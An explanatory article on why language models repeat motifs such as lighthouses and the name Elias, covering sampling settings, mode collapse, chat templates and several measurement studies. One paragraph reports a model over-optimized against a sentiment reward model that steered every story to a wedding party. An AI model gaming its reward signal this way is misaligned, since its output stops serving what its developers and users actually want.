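# Sameness and recurring motifs in what language models write when the choice is theirs

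## How a language model can write freely and still repeat itself

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Some prompts have one right answer. An open-ended prompt, such as "Write a metaphor about time", has many acceptable answers, and a free-writing prompt, such as "Write about anything you want", also leaves the subject and form to the model. Researchers who collect thousands of replies to these prompts keep finding the same names, places, occupations and images, often across models from rival companies. A motif is an element that recurs in this way across separately generated texts.

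In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, requests no more specific than "Write a story" or "Tell me a story". They sent each of five wordings to each model 1,000 times, collecting 20,000 stories. A lighthouse appears in 51% of them, and the name Elias, rare in published fiction, appears in more than a quarter. One story from Google's model contains the sentence "Elias had been the keeper for forty years". Of the stories from Anthropic's model, 56% have the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

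Readers can notice the repetition only when they compare many stories, since a lighthouse is a good setting for any single one. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* (2024), Gwern argues that developers paid the repetition little attention partly because standard tests score each output in isolation, so a model loses no marks for producing the same good story every time.

### Drawing words from a distribution

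A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, about four characters long according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The stories in the lighthouse experiment averaged 640 words, so each took roughly 800 to 1,100 draws. Early draws affect later ones. Once "lighthouse" appears in the first sentence, "keeper" becomes far more probable in the second.

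Two settings, temperature and top-p, change the odds before each token is drawn. For a temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then divides the results by their total so that they again add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favors the more probable tokens, and a higher one gives improbable tokens a better chance. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software takes the most probable token every time. For top-p, the software ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps them until their probabilities add up to p, and discards the rest.

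Suppose a prompt asks for the setting of a story in one word, each possible answer is a single token, and the model's probabilities are 0.60 for "lighthouse", 0.20 for "village", 0.10 for "library", 0.06 for "harbor" and 0.04 for "desert". Two people send this prompt on different days. The chance that both get "lighthouse" is 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. The chances that both get one of the other four answers are 0.04, 0.01, 0.0036 and 0.0016, which brings the total chance of a match to 0.4152, or about 42%. The model has no record of the first request when it answers the second, and nothing in the procedure is designed to make the answers consistent. If all five answers were equally probable, the two people would still get the same answer 20% of the time.

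| Answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 0.600 | 0.867 | 0.391 | 0.667 |
| village | 0.200 | 0.096 | 0.226 | 0.222 |
| library | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.159 | 0.111 |
| harbor | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.124 | 0 |
| desert | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0 |
| Chance that two answers agree | 42% | 76% | 25% | 51% |

Temperature never changes the order of the answers, so "lighthouse" leads in every column. A top-p of 0.9, which *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used in its main comparison of models, makes agreement more frequent because it removes "harbor" and "desert" from the draw. Rare answers are easy to miss even when they stay in the draw. At T = 1 with no top-p cut, ten requests fail to produce "desert" about two times in three (0.96 to the tenth power is 0.66), and a reader of those ten answers could wrongly conclude that the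 model could never give that answer.

Unlike one-word answers, two whole stories will almost never match word for word, because the probability of any exact sequence of a thousand tokens is tiny. But the probability of a motif is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories that contain it, and that sum can be large. A lighthouse can therefore appear in half of 20,000 texts even when the texts differ in nearly every sentence.

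Short answers from real models look much like the invented ones. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", most of them eight times. The 816 usable answers contained 122 different words, but 372 of the answers were "serendipity". Two answers drawn at random would both be "serendipity" about 21% of the time.

Users cannot always adjust the odds. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature and top-p among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0 from all 105 models in the panel, 47 kept varying their answers as before, including every Claude model and every OpenAI model from GPT-5 on. For those models, a researcher observes the distribution of answers under whatever settings the company has chosen.

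### Where the probabilities come from

Sampling explains how an uneven distribution turns into repetition. The unevenness itself comes from training, which has three main stages.

Developers first train the model to predict text. They run it over an enormous collection (for OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's openly documented model, about 3.9 billion documents, most of them written by people) and adjust it to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting base model has the lowest error when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 3 in 100 documents continue a certain opening in a certain way, for example, the best probability for that continuation is 3%. A base model's output therefore tends to be about as varied as the text it learned from. However, a base model makes a poor assistant. After "Write a story" it may well go on with a second homework exercise, since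 that is what follows such a line on many web pages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on a much smaller set of example conversations, with good answers supplied by people or other models. OLMo's set has about 2.15 million examples. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now comes from one kind of author, a helpful assistant replying to a request. If the example answers tend to open stories in a similar way, the model will become more likely to open its own stories that way.

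Preference training then uses judgments of quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and they adjust the language model until its answers score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. Preference training no longer teaches the model to match the frequencies in a body of text, and a good answer scores equally well however often the model gives it. This is one reason to expect the model to concentrate probability on a few answers.

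### Mode collapse and its early history

The mode of a distribution is its most probable member, "lighthouse" in the example above. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few modes even though many other outputs would be acceptable. A model that always answers "56" when asked for seven times eight has not collapsed, because no other answer would be acceptable. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator that tended to produce a few convincing pictures repeatedly. It still applies to images, and Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* counts "the Midjourney look", the recognizable style of one popular image generator, as an example.

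Mode collapse is different from model collapse, which is a decay over generations of models. Developers train a model on text that an earlier model generated, then train another on that model's text, and the rare kinds of text disappear first. A single model can show mode collapse on the day of its release, after training mostly on human writing.

The term entered discussion of language models largely through a forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Asked "Are bugs real?", davinci gave answers that went off in all directions. The answers of text-davinci-002, at temperature 1, were nearly identical and all maintained that the question has no one answer. The model's probability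 for its next token was frequently above 99%. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. (The comparison is a little loose. Janus thought that text-davinci-002 probably descended from a different base model, code-davinci-002, but that model's random numbers usually resembled davinci's.)

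Janus also tried the obvious remedy of raising the temperature. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became nonsense. This is less surprising given the formula for temperature, which turns a ratio of r between two probabilities into r to the power 1/T. A token that is 1,000 times as probable as a sensible alternative is therefore still 100 times as probable at T = 1.5. Tens of thousands of senseless tokens gain in the same way, and their combined probability can exceed that of the sensible alternatives long before any single sensible alternative becomes likely.

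Another experiment in the post suggests that a run of confident single draws does not fully explain the repetition. Janus altered the reply about bugs partway through, in one case by inserting a claim that some people naively take shadows for substance, and let the model continue. The continuation fitted the inserted words, then ended with the same closing sentence as before, word for word. Janus called such endpoints attractors and reported an extreme case that the researcher Paul Christiano had described from his time at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally pushed a model too far toward text that a reward model scored as positive in sentiment. Whatever story opening the team supplied, the continuation ended at a wedding party.

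The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF". That turned out to be wrong about the model in question. Within two weeks Janus had published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), on learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI's own documentation then described the method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7. The follow-up post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) went further and reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model. It measured collapse as a fall in entropy, a number that is high when probability is spread out and zero when one output is certain. (The five-answer example has an entropy of 1.67 bits, against 2.32 for five equally probable answers.)

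RLHF may still have contributed. Jan Leike of OpenAI told one commenter on the correction that the highly rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning could have copied a narrowness that RLHF had produced. The wedding parties also came from optimization against a reward model. Still, the episode shows that a model can have strong mode collapse without RLHF in its own training, so the collapse alone is not enough to tell which stage caused it.

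### Repetition within a model and likeness between models

Janus looked at one model at a time, but the lighthouse stories came from four developers' models. Jiang and colleagues distinguish intra-model repetition, which is similarity among one model's repeated answers to the same prompt, from inter-model homogeneity, which is similarity among different models' answers to it. They reported a great deal of both, though Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much their measurements prove.

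A model can repeat itself without resembling other models. In the one-word census, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while the usual answer across the panel was cheddar. A hundred models could each name the same cheese every time, and each could still name a different cheese from the rest.

Models can also be alike when none of them repeats itself much. If two models both draw evenly from the same hundred story settings, two stories from one model share a setting only 1% of the time, but a reader who tires of one model's settings will find the same ones in the other. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model in Parikh's panel, is close to a real example. At the ordinary temperature, its answers varied widely and it ranked among the most unusual models. At temperature 0, which leaves only the most probable answer, it became the most conventional of all 105.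 Sampling at the ordinary temperature had hidden that its most probable answers were also the most common ones across models.

This independence is limited when the test is whether single answers match. The match rate between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of one model's probability times the other's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum cannot exceed the geometric mean of the rates at which each model matches itself. If two models give the same answer 40% of the time, then for at least one of them, two of its own answers must match at least 40% of the time. Frequent matches between models therefore always partly reflect repetition within them, so readers of a study need both rates.

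How similar is the writing, within a model and between models, beyond the agreement expected among any sensible answers to the same prompt? And what does that similarity show about the model? A lighthouse in half of all stories might reflect something like a taste, which should also show up in the model's other choices. It might equally reflect only that training happened to give lighthouses a high probability, like the 0.60 in the example.

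## Choosing a prompt that leaves the subject to the model

How similar the writing looks depends partly on the prompt. No prompt is neutral, because any text makes some continuations more likely than others. Researchers have mostly used three kinds. A near-empty prompt is a fragment, such as "Actually," or a lone question mark, which the model continues. A bare genre request, such as "Write a story", sets the form and leaves the subject open. A free-writing prompt, such as "Write about anything you want", explicitly lets the model choose the subject, but it also mentions wanting and choosing, which the model can then write about.

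Studies also differ in how much of the chat template they keep. The template is the set of special markers that chatbot software puts around a message to show where the user's turn starts and where the assistant's reply should begin. Developers typically introduce these markers only in SFT and preference training, so the model has learned to associate them with helpful replies. Studies that use genre requests or grants of freedom generally keep the template, while those that use near-empty input often remove most or all of it.

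### Continuing from almost nothing

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts, 16,000 from each of 16 models. They wrote 36 opening fragments in six styles:

- conversational openers, such as "Actually,"
- reasoning phrases, such as "Let's think step by step."
- statements, such as "I want to talk about something."
- questions, such as "Shall we explore something?"
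- openings of research papers, such as "This study analyzes"
- bare punctuation

None of the fragments names a person, a place or a subject. For each text, the software picked a fragment at random and let the model continue for up to 4,096 tokens, at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Kwon and Zou used only models with downloadable weights, so that no company could add its own instructions.

They also left out the chat template. With the template, a model often treated "Let's think step by step." as an unclear request and briefly asked what the user wanted to think through.

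OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, then labeled each text with a broad category, such as mathematics, and a narrower one, such as topology. It had no fixed list to choose from. Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8% of texts that received no usable label. The rest covered subjects including law, cooking and archaeology, and 123 categories had at least 50 texts each.

Within that range, the four model families differed in what they wrote. Programming made up 27.1% of the GPT-OSS texts and mathematics 24.6%. Llama models most often produced literature (9.1%), followed by psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek models wrote about religion more than the others did, but still in fewer than one text in twenty. Qwen models produced a distinct cluster of multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect reflects exam material in the training data.

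| Family | Models | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert | Average length of a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 2 | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% | 42 characters |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% | 143 characters |
| Llama (Meta) | 5 | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% | 218 characters |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% | 250 characters |

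The families also differed within programming. GPT-OSS texts were mostly about algorithm design, while Llama and Qwen texts leaned toward Python and DeepSeek texts toward Fortran. Still, programming and mathematics were among the top five categories in every family.

The habits differ mostly between model families, and much less between models in the same family. On a scale where 1 means identical category frequencies, the larger and smaller GPT-OSS models scored 0.94, and the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of one Qwen model scored 0.93. The two DeepSeek models were less alike. Kwon and Zou also trained a simple classifier on the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. From a single text, it identified the right family 80.4% of the time but the right model only 49.6% of the time.

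The last column of the table concerns a side effect of the method. In 6.8% of the texts, the model repeated one phrase over and over. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeats filled at least 5% of the text. More than 96% of these loops ran until the token limit. Before labeling these texts, they cut each one where its loop began, and they studied the loops separately. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. GPT-OSS models tended to repeat scraps of formatting, such as empty code blocks. Some Llama loops contained links to social media accounts, and in one text the Facebook and Instagram links led to real personal accounts when they checked in January 2026.

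All 16 models in the study had gone through assistant training, and giving them a near-empty input without the template does not undo that training. Stock phrases of a polite assistant, such as "let me know" and "feel free to", turn up in more than a quarter of the degenerate texts from both GPT-OSS and Qwen. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, therefore overstates what the method shows when it describes the results as a glimpse of what the model learned "before alignment and prompting take over".

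A related experiment in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different reading. The researchers gave OLMo 2 only the markers that open a user's turn, and the model wrote a user's question and then answered it. Many of these texts were close copies of examples in OLMo's published SFT data. One was an arithmetic question with the same numbers and correct answer but different wrong options. Comparing embeddings found such cases, while ordinary string matching missed at least nine in ten. Kwon and Zou used no template markers, so the finding does not transfer directly to their work, but it makes it plausible that exam questions and coding problems appear after "Actually," because the model trained on so many of them. Kwon and Zou also warn against treating the frequencies as a measure of ability. GPT-OSS models hardly ever produced legal text,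 but they do not necessarily do worse on legal tests.

### Essays on anything

The results were very different when the prompt explicitly granted freedom. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) mainly studied which of two tasks a model picks, but they also collected 20 essays from each of 20 models, made by ten companies. The prompt began "Write about anything you want" and continued "You have complete freedom to choose any topic, format, and style." Elsewhere in the paper they describe this task as an offer of "free time", but in the appendix, which prints the prompts, those words appear only in the prompt for a separate task with software tools. A mention of leisure therefore cannot explain the mood of the essays.

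Meta's Llama 3.3 70B labeled each essay with a tone, a main theme and several other attributes. The tone was "contemplative" for 336 of the 400 essays (84%), "whimsical" for 19 and "lyrical" for 17. Themes varied far more. The most common were memory, with 38 essays (9.5%), and attention, with 28 (7%). Other popular themes included silence, stillness, imperfection and the ordinary.

The match rate used in the one-word example, here the chance that two essays drawn at random share a label, is about 71% for tone. For theme it is at most about 7%, since no theme other than memory covers more than 28 essays.

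The tone total also shows that most of the models share the habit. Only 64 essays had some other tone. A model with fewer than 10 contemplative essays out of 20 must have written at least 11 of those 64, so at most five models can fall below half. The theme totals don't show that most models share a theme, because two models that wrote about little else could have written all 38 essays on memory. Such a lopsided split is unlikely, though, because Wang and colleagues report that the models' abstract keywords were similar.

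Part of the gap between 84% and 9.5% comes from how finely the labels divide the essays. "Contemplative" fits an essay on memory as well as one on silence or stillness. Grouping those three subjects under "inner life" would make theme much more concentrated, and separating wistful essays from serene ones would make tone less concentrated. The safest reading is that the models wrote in a similar manner about related subjects, with no single subject dominant.

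### Why one method finds differences and the other finds likeness

The chat template probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The choice of models does not explain it, since both tested GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five assistant models the same instructions with and without the chat template. One instruction was to generate a random news item. The 1,024 headlines written without the template covered topics that included sports, health and politics, while those written with it were overwhelmingly about science. Across nine tasks, the models wrote more varied text without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. Replacing the template's special markers with the ordinary words "user" and "assistant" still produced less varied output than the instruction alone.

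Yun and colleagues also measured entropy at each token and found that the template lowered it early in the text, where the subject is usually chosen. Answers written without the template were more varied, but those written with it won more often when a reward model compared them for quality.

Kwon and Zou ran a similar check on the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", which Jiang and colleagues had used to show similarities between models. They drew 50 answers from each of 14 models. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. The evidence is a plot of embeddings with examples, so the size of the change is uncertain, but it is in the same direction as the change Yun and colleagues found.

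A likely explanation is that the template makes every model write as an assistant answering a request, and companies train their assistants toward similar ideals. Without the template, a model continues a document, and the documents and exercises companies train on may differ more than their ideals do.

The two studies also labeled different properties of the texts. Kwon and Zou sorted texts by discipline, which separates a proof from a love story but might put most of the 400 essays under philosophy or literature. Wang and colleagues' most striking figure is about tone, which hardly applies to a text like a sorting algorithm.

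Both results can therefore be true of the same model, because each study samples from P(text | input), the probabilities of texts given a certain input. No P(text) exists without an input, so neither result is more real than the other. Researchers studying the sameness that chatbot users encounter should keep the template, because users' requests pass through it. Near-empty input is better for finding traces of the training data.

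### What can distort the result

The wording of the prompt may itself lead to reflective writing. A person told to write about anything, with complete freedom, might well produce a page about attention, aimlessness or the ordinary, and a model trained on such pages could do the same. A plainer prompt that gives the same freedom, such as "Pick a subject and write a page about it", would test this. If the share of contemplative pieces fell from 84% to 40% under that prompt, the original phrasing would account for about half of that share.

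In Kwon and Zou's data, a prompt's wording affected the model's subject even when the prompt named none. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational openers, reasoning phrases and punctuation, while the openings of research papers led more often to medicine and biology. Kwon and Zou split the 36 fragments into random halves and found nearly the same category frequencies in both. However, each half contained three fragments of every style, so this comparison could not reveal whether the mix of styles affected the results. A set with twice as many research-paper openings would probably have produced more text about medicine.

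An instruction can also restrict the freedom it grants. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) told each model that it "can do what you want", just after describing it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration". If the agents then explore, the instructions are an obvious possible cause.

A researcher may not see all the instructions a model receives, because a company can add a hidden system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the user's message. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API. The model gave the right date, which it could not have learned in training. After Willison added his own system prompt, "speak french", the model gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

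The hidden text may also cover style. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a user posted what appears to be the hidden message for GPT-5.2, one of the 20 models that wrote essays. The text, which OpenAI has not confirmed, includes instructions to be "concise and information-dense" and to "engage warmly and honestly". Such wording could change the tone or length of one company's essays, but it could not easily explain a contemplative tone across models from ten companies unless most of them had added similar instructions. Asking a model for the date is an easy first test for a hidden prompt, although a model that fails to give it may still have a hidden prompt about something else.

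Each study relied mainly on one model to label its texts, and that model had also written some of them. Kwon and Zou checked their labels by having two other models relabel 32,768 texts. Any two of the three labelers agreed on 72% to 75% of the texts, and the main differences between families remained.

The essay labels need such a check more, because tone is harder to judge than subject. When Wang and colleagues had 20 models label a set of questions for another experiment, agreement on emotional tone was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The essay labeler's instructions also included example labels. If "contemplative" was one of them, the labeler may have used it too often.

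Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much damage machine labels can do. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The errors were most frequent where an effect was close to the threshold of statistical significance, and a gap between 84% and 5% is nowhere near it. The more serious risk for the essays is a labeler that applies one word to almost any thoughtful prose. Human readers could expose that with a modest sample. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, 100 human labels used alone kept false positives to around 10%, against 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction. (Human labels are not always the better standard. Kwon and Zou labeled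 about 100 texts by hand and found the work unreliable, because the subjects ranged so widely.)

Finally, 20 essays are too few to describe a single model's themes. Suppose two models each write about memory exactly 10% of the time. In 20 essays, each model has a 12% chance of never writing about memory and a 13% chance of doing so at least four times. A reader who saw zero essays about memory from one model and four from the other could easily conclude that the models differ. A theme that never appears in 20 essays could still have a true rate as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard. If it never appears in 1,000 essays, the upper limit is 0.3%. The pooled tone figure, based on 400 essays, is much more reliable than any claim about one model's favorite theme.

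### A sounder design

A better study would use several wordings of the same offer. Adding more texts from a single wording makes the estimate for that wording more precise, but it reveals nothing about how much the result depends on the words. With k wordings and n texts from each, the standard error of a motif's average share p is roughly

√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)),

where τ is the standard deviation of the motif's true share from one wording to another. Suppose a motif appears in about half of all texts and τ is 10 percentage points. A thousand texts from one wording give a standard error of about 10 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. A hundred texts from each of ten wordings cost the same and give about 3.5 points.

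Each text should come from a fresh session. If a researcher asks for a second essay in the same conversation, the first essay is part of the input, and the model may continue its theme or avoid it. The agents told to explore received their full history at the start of every cycle, so their later texts are not independent samples of what they would freely choose.

The results should then appear separately for each wording. Hamilton and Mimno's five story requests would have allowed this, but their headline figures pool the wordings. "Tell me a story" might suggest a bedtime tale more strongly than "Write a story" does, and a pooled figure would hide the difference. A motif that keeps roughly the same share under every wording is unlikely to come from the phrasing of any one request. If it appears under only one, researchers should first check whether that wording caused it.

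## Counting the names, places and words that recur

A researcher has to decide what counts as a repetition. Words are the easiest to count, because a program can find every "lighthouse" without interpreting the stories. Names and occupations take more work, because they require recognizing that Elias is a character and that keeper is his job. Recent studies usually use another language model to do this.

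### From 20,000 stories to 11 words

Hamilton and Mimno ran their story requests on small, cheap models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Allen Institute's OLMo 7B Thinking. The whole collection cost $180. They say that larger models from the same families write similar stories, but they give no figures, so their counts cover only the small models.

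The researchers took their word list from the stories instead of choosing suspect words in advance. A fifth model, GPT-5.4-nano, copied out the characters' first names, the settings and the occupations from each story, and the researchers checked that every copied phrase occurred there. They then split the phrases at the spaces, so "lighthouse keeper" became two candidate words. For each story and category, they kept the candidate that was most common in the whole collection, and they dropped any word that fewer than two of the four models had used. After they removed incoherent entries, 663 words remained: 345 for occupations, 247 for places and 71 names.

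To choose a core from these, they used changepoint analysis, a statistical method for finding where the behavior of a sequence shifts. For each category, they measured how the number of stories covered grows as words are added to the list. The first few words each add hundreds or thousands of stories, and later ones add far fewer. The words before the first shift form the core: three names, seven occupations and one place. Another 50 words fall between the first and second shifts, including "village", "attic" and "Marcus".

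At least one of the 11 core words appears in 88.3% of the stories, and at least one word from the full list of 61 appears in 98%. Almost half (49.1%) combine a name, an occupation and a place from the list. The table gives the five most common core words. Its last five columns show occurrences per million words, with contemporary novels for comparison.

| Word | Share of stories | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo | Novels |
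|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| keeper | 48.1% | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 | 7.2 |
| Elias | 26.5% | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 16.7% | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 13.1% | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |

The other six core words are "clockmaker", "baker", "fisherman", "librarian", "mayor" and "conductor". Each occurs in between 1.9% and 6.6% of the stories.

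### How unusual the words are

The novels come from CONLIT, a collection of 2,700 English-language books published between 2007 and 2021, with about 287 million words. "Elias" occurs roughly 775 times in them, or 2.7 times per million words, and about 31,000 times in the 12.8 million words of generated stories, or 2,428 times per million. That makes it about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories. "Lighthouse" is about 550 times as frequent in the stories as in the novels. For "baker" and "mayor" the ratio is only 7 or 8, so the core list includes both real oddities and words that any story about a village might use.

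Novels are a poor match for stories of a few hundred words. Hamilton and Mimno also counted the core words in 272,600 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Only 235 of the stories (0.09%) mention a lighthouse, and 50 mention an Elias. At most 1.4% contain any of the 11 core words, based on the sum of the counts for each word.

The large contrast with 88.3% is partly a result of how the researchers chose the 11 words. They picked words that were common in the generated stories, and any collection's most common words will be rarer somewhere else. The same procedure applied to the Reddit stories might pick "house", "city" and "doctor", which could cover a large share of them. Reddit authors also answer specific prompts, many of which left little room for a lighthouse. The figures for single rare words are better evidence than the total, since a lighthouse in every second story would be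 unusual under any plausible choice of method.

Rates per million words and shares of stories can also rank the same motifs differently. "Mara" appears in fewer stories than "Elias" but has more than twice its pooled rate, 5,200 per million words against 2,428. Stories with a Mara repeat her name about 20 times, while those with an Elias repeat his about 6 times. The main reason is story length. The rates for the separate models fit the pooled rates only if GPT-5.4-Mini, the model that favors Mara, wrote about half of all the words but a quarter of the stories. If each model had equal weight, "Elias" would lead by about 3,100 to 2,700. The share of stories is the safer measure of how often readers meet a motif.

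### Shared motifs and family signatures

In a local news report, *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026), Hamilton says that language models asked for a story "all tend to write the exact same one". The table supports this for the setting. Even GPT-5.4-Mini, which uses "lighthouse" least, uses it at about 240 times the rate in the novels. The lowest rate for "keeper" among the models is about 100 times the rate in the novels.

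The names are much less evenly spread across the models. Gemini writes "Elias" more than a thousand times as often as Claude does, but uses "Mara" less often than human novelists do. Claude rarely uses any of the three names. A reader who knew only the hero's name could often guess which of the four models wrote the story, but knowing that it had a lighthouse would help little.

The filtering step probably hides more of these signatures. A word had to come from at least two of the four models to stay on the list, so a name that only Claude used would have been dropped before the counting began. The procedure suits a search for shared vocabulary, but it can't show how much the models' vocabularies differ.

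Whether a name is a signature also depends on which models are compared. "Elara" looks specific to OLMo in the table, but it was among the three most frequent names for 12 of the 20 models compared in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), including models from Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Nvidia. The paper counted versions with image input or extra reasoning as separate models.

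Their stories were not free writing. Each had to include the same five pictograms in a fixed order, given either as an image or as a list of words, and the stories were in English, Spanish, French or German. The study mainly tests ways to stop models from repeating names, but it first measures the repetition with nothing done about it, in about 200 stories per model. Its measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N named characters, the chance is

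Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

If a model names three characters Elara, one Leo and one Mara, the chance that two different characters picked at random share a name is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 30%. This is the match rate from the one-word example, corrected because a character cannot be paired with itself. The average across the models was 7.3%, and individual models ranged from 1.4% to 18.8%. A model typically gave its most frequent name to about 21% of its named characters. That name alone produces a match rate of about 0.21 × 0.21, or 4.4%, so it accounts for most of the matches.

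Popularity among parents does not explain the favorites. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the five most frequent generated names in each language with the top five in a civil register. The lists shared no names except in French, where Leo topped both, with 16.6% of generated characters and 0.7% of births. The favorites also changed with the language. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B often named its heroes Tiber in English, but never in Spanish or French.

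Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite appears in both this study and the lighthouse study, and "Elias" was its most common name in both. In the pictogram stories, "Elias" led in all four languages, so the model's use of the name does not depend on the words "Write a story". Removing the pictograms for 15 of the models did make the stories more alike overall, raising the average embedding similarity from 0.27 to 0.31.

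### A million poems

Recurring words can be studied in poems whose subject is fixed. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) took 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects from the Poetry Foundation, an online collection of English-language poetry, and paired every form with every subject, giving 3,720 combinations, such as a haiku about incarceration.

For each combination, 19 models each wrote a request for a poem. Their instruction, which the researchers call a metaprompt, was to write a clear prompt asking another model for an original poem in that form on that subject. This produced 70,680 requests, and 16 open-weight models answered every one, for a total of about 1.13 million poems. Llama 3.1 8B's requests averaged 10 words, and those from Mistral's Ministral models averaged more than 60. Using many wordings limits the effect of any unlucky one, but it can't remove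 habits that all 19 request writers share. If most of them ask for vivid imagery, the poems will reflect it.

To measure repetition, Matthews and Hamilton reduced each poem to its set of distinct content words, leaving out words like "the" and "of". For poems i and j with word sets Wᵢ and Wⱼ, the Jaccard similarity is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(i, j) = |Wᵢ ∩ Wⱼ| / |Wᵢ ∪ Wⱼ|.

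The similarity score runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical sets of words. Two haiku from the study, written by different models for the same request about incarceration, open with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". One has 12 content words and the other has 10. They share "cold", "walls" and "confine", so together they contain 19 different words and their similarity is 3/19, or 0.16. Two poems can therefore have a score that sounds low even though a reader would find them strikingly alike.

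The main score is the average similarity over all pairs of poems that one model wrote in one form on one subject. It ranged from 0.082 for couplets to 0.159 for haiku, and from 0.096 for OLMo 3.1 32B to 0.148 for the two smallest Qwen models. Poems about prison will share "walls" and "cells" whoever writes them, so the researchers built a baseline by mixing poems from different models on the same subject and in the same form. Every model scored above this baseline. Each model's poems are more like one another than like other models' poems on the same assignment, which is direct evidence that models have individual habits.

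Differences between models or forms are harder to interpret, because Jaccard similarity rises with length. A model can look more repetitive just because it writes longer poems. If two poems each draw 20 words at random from a pool of 1,000, their expected similarity is about 0.01. If they each draw 100 words, it is about 0.05.

Counting single words avoids much of this difficulty and distinguishes habits that all the models share from those of one model family. "Light" appeared in more than 40% of the poems by each of the 16 models, and in 65% of those by the smallest Ministral model. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Gemma models but in no more than 2% of any other model's. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and "world" reached 63% in the Qwen family. Although the poems had 248 different subjects, every model used at least one word besides "light" in a third or more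 of its poems.

"Light" is the best candidate so far for a motif characteristic of language models in general. It also occurs in 84% of the lighthouse study's stories, which came from a mostly different set of models. But the two studies share an author and one model family, and "light" is a very common English word. Neither study reports how many human stories or poems contain it.

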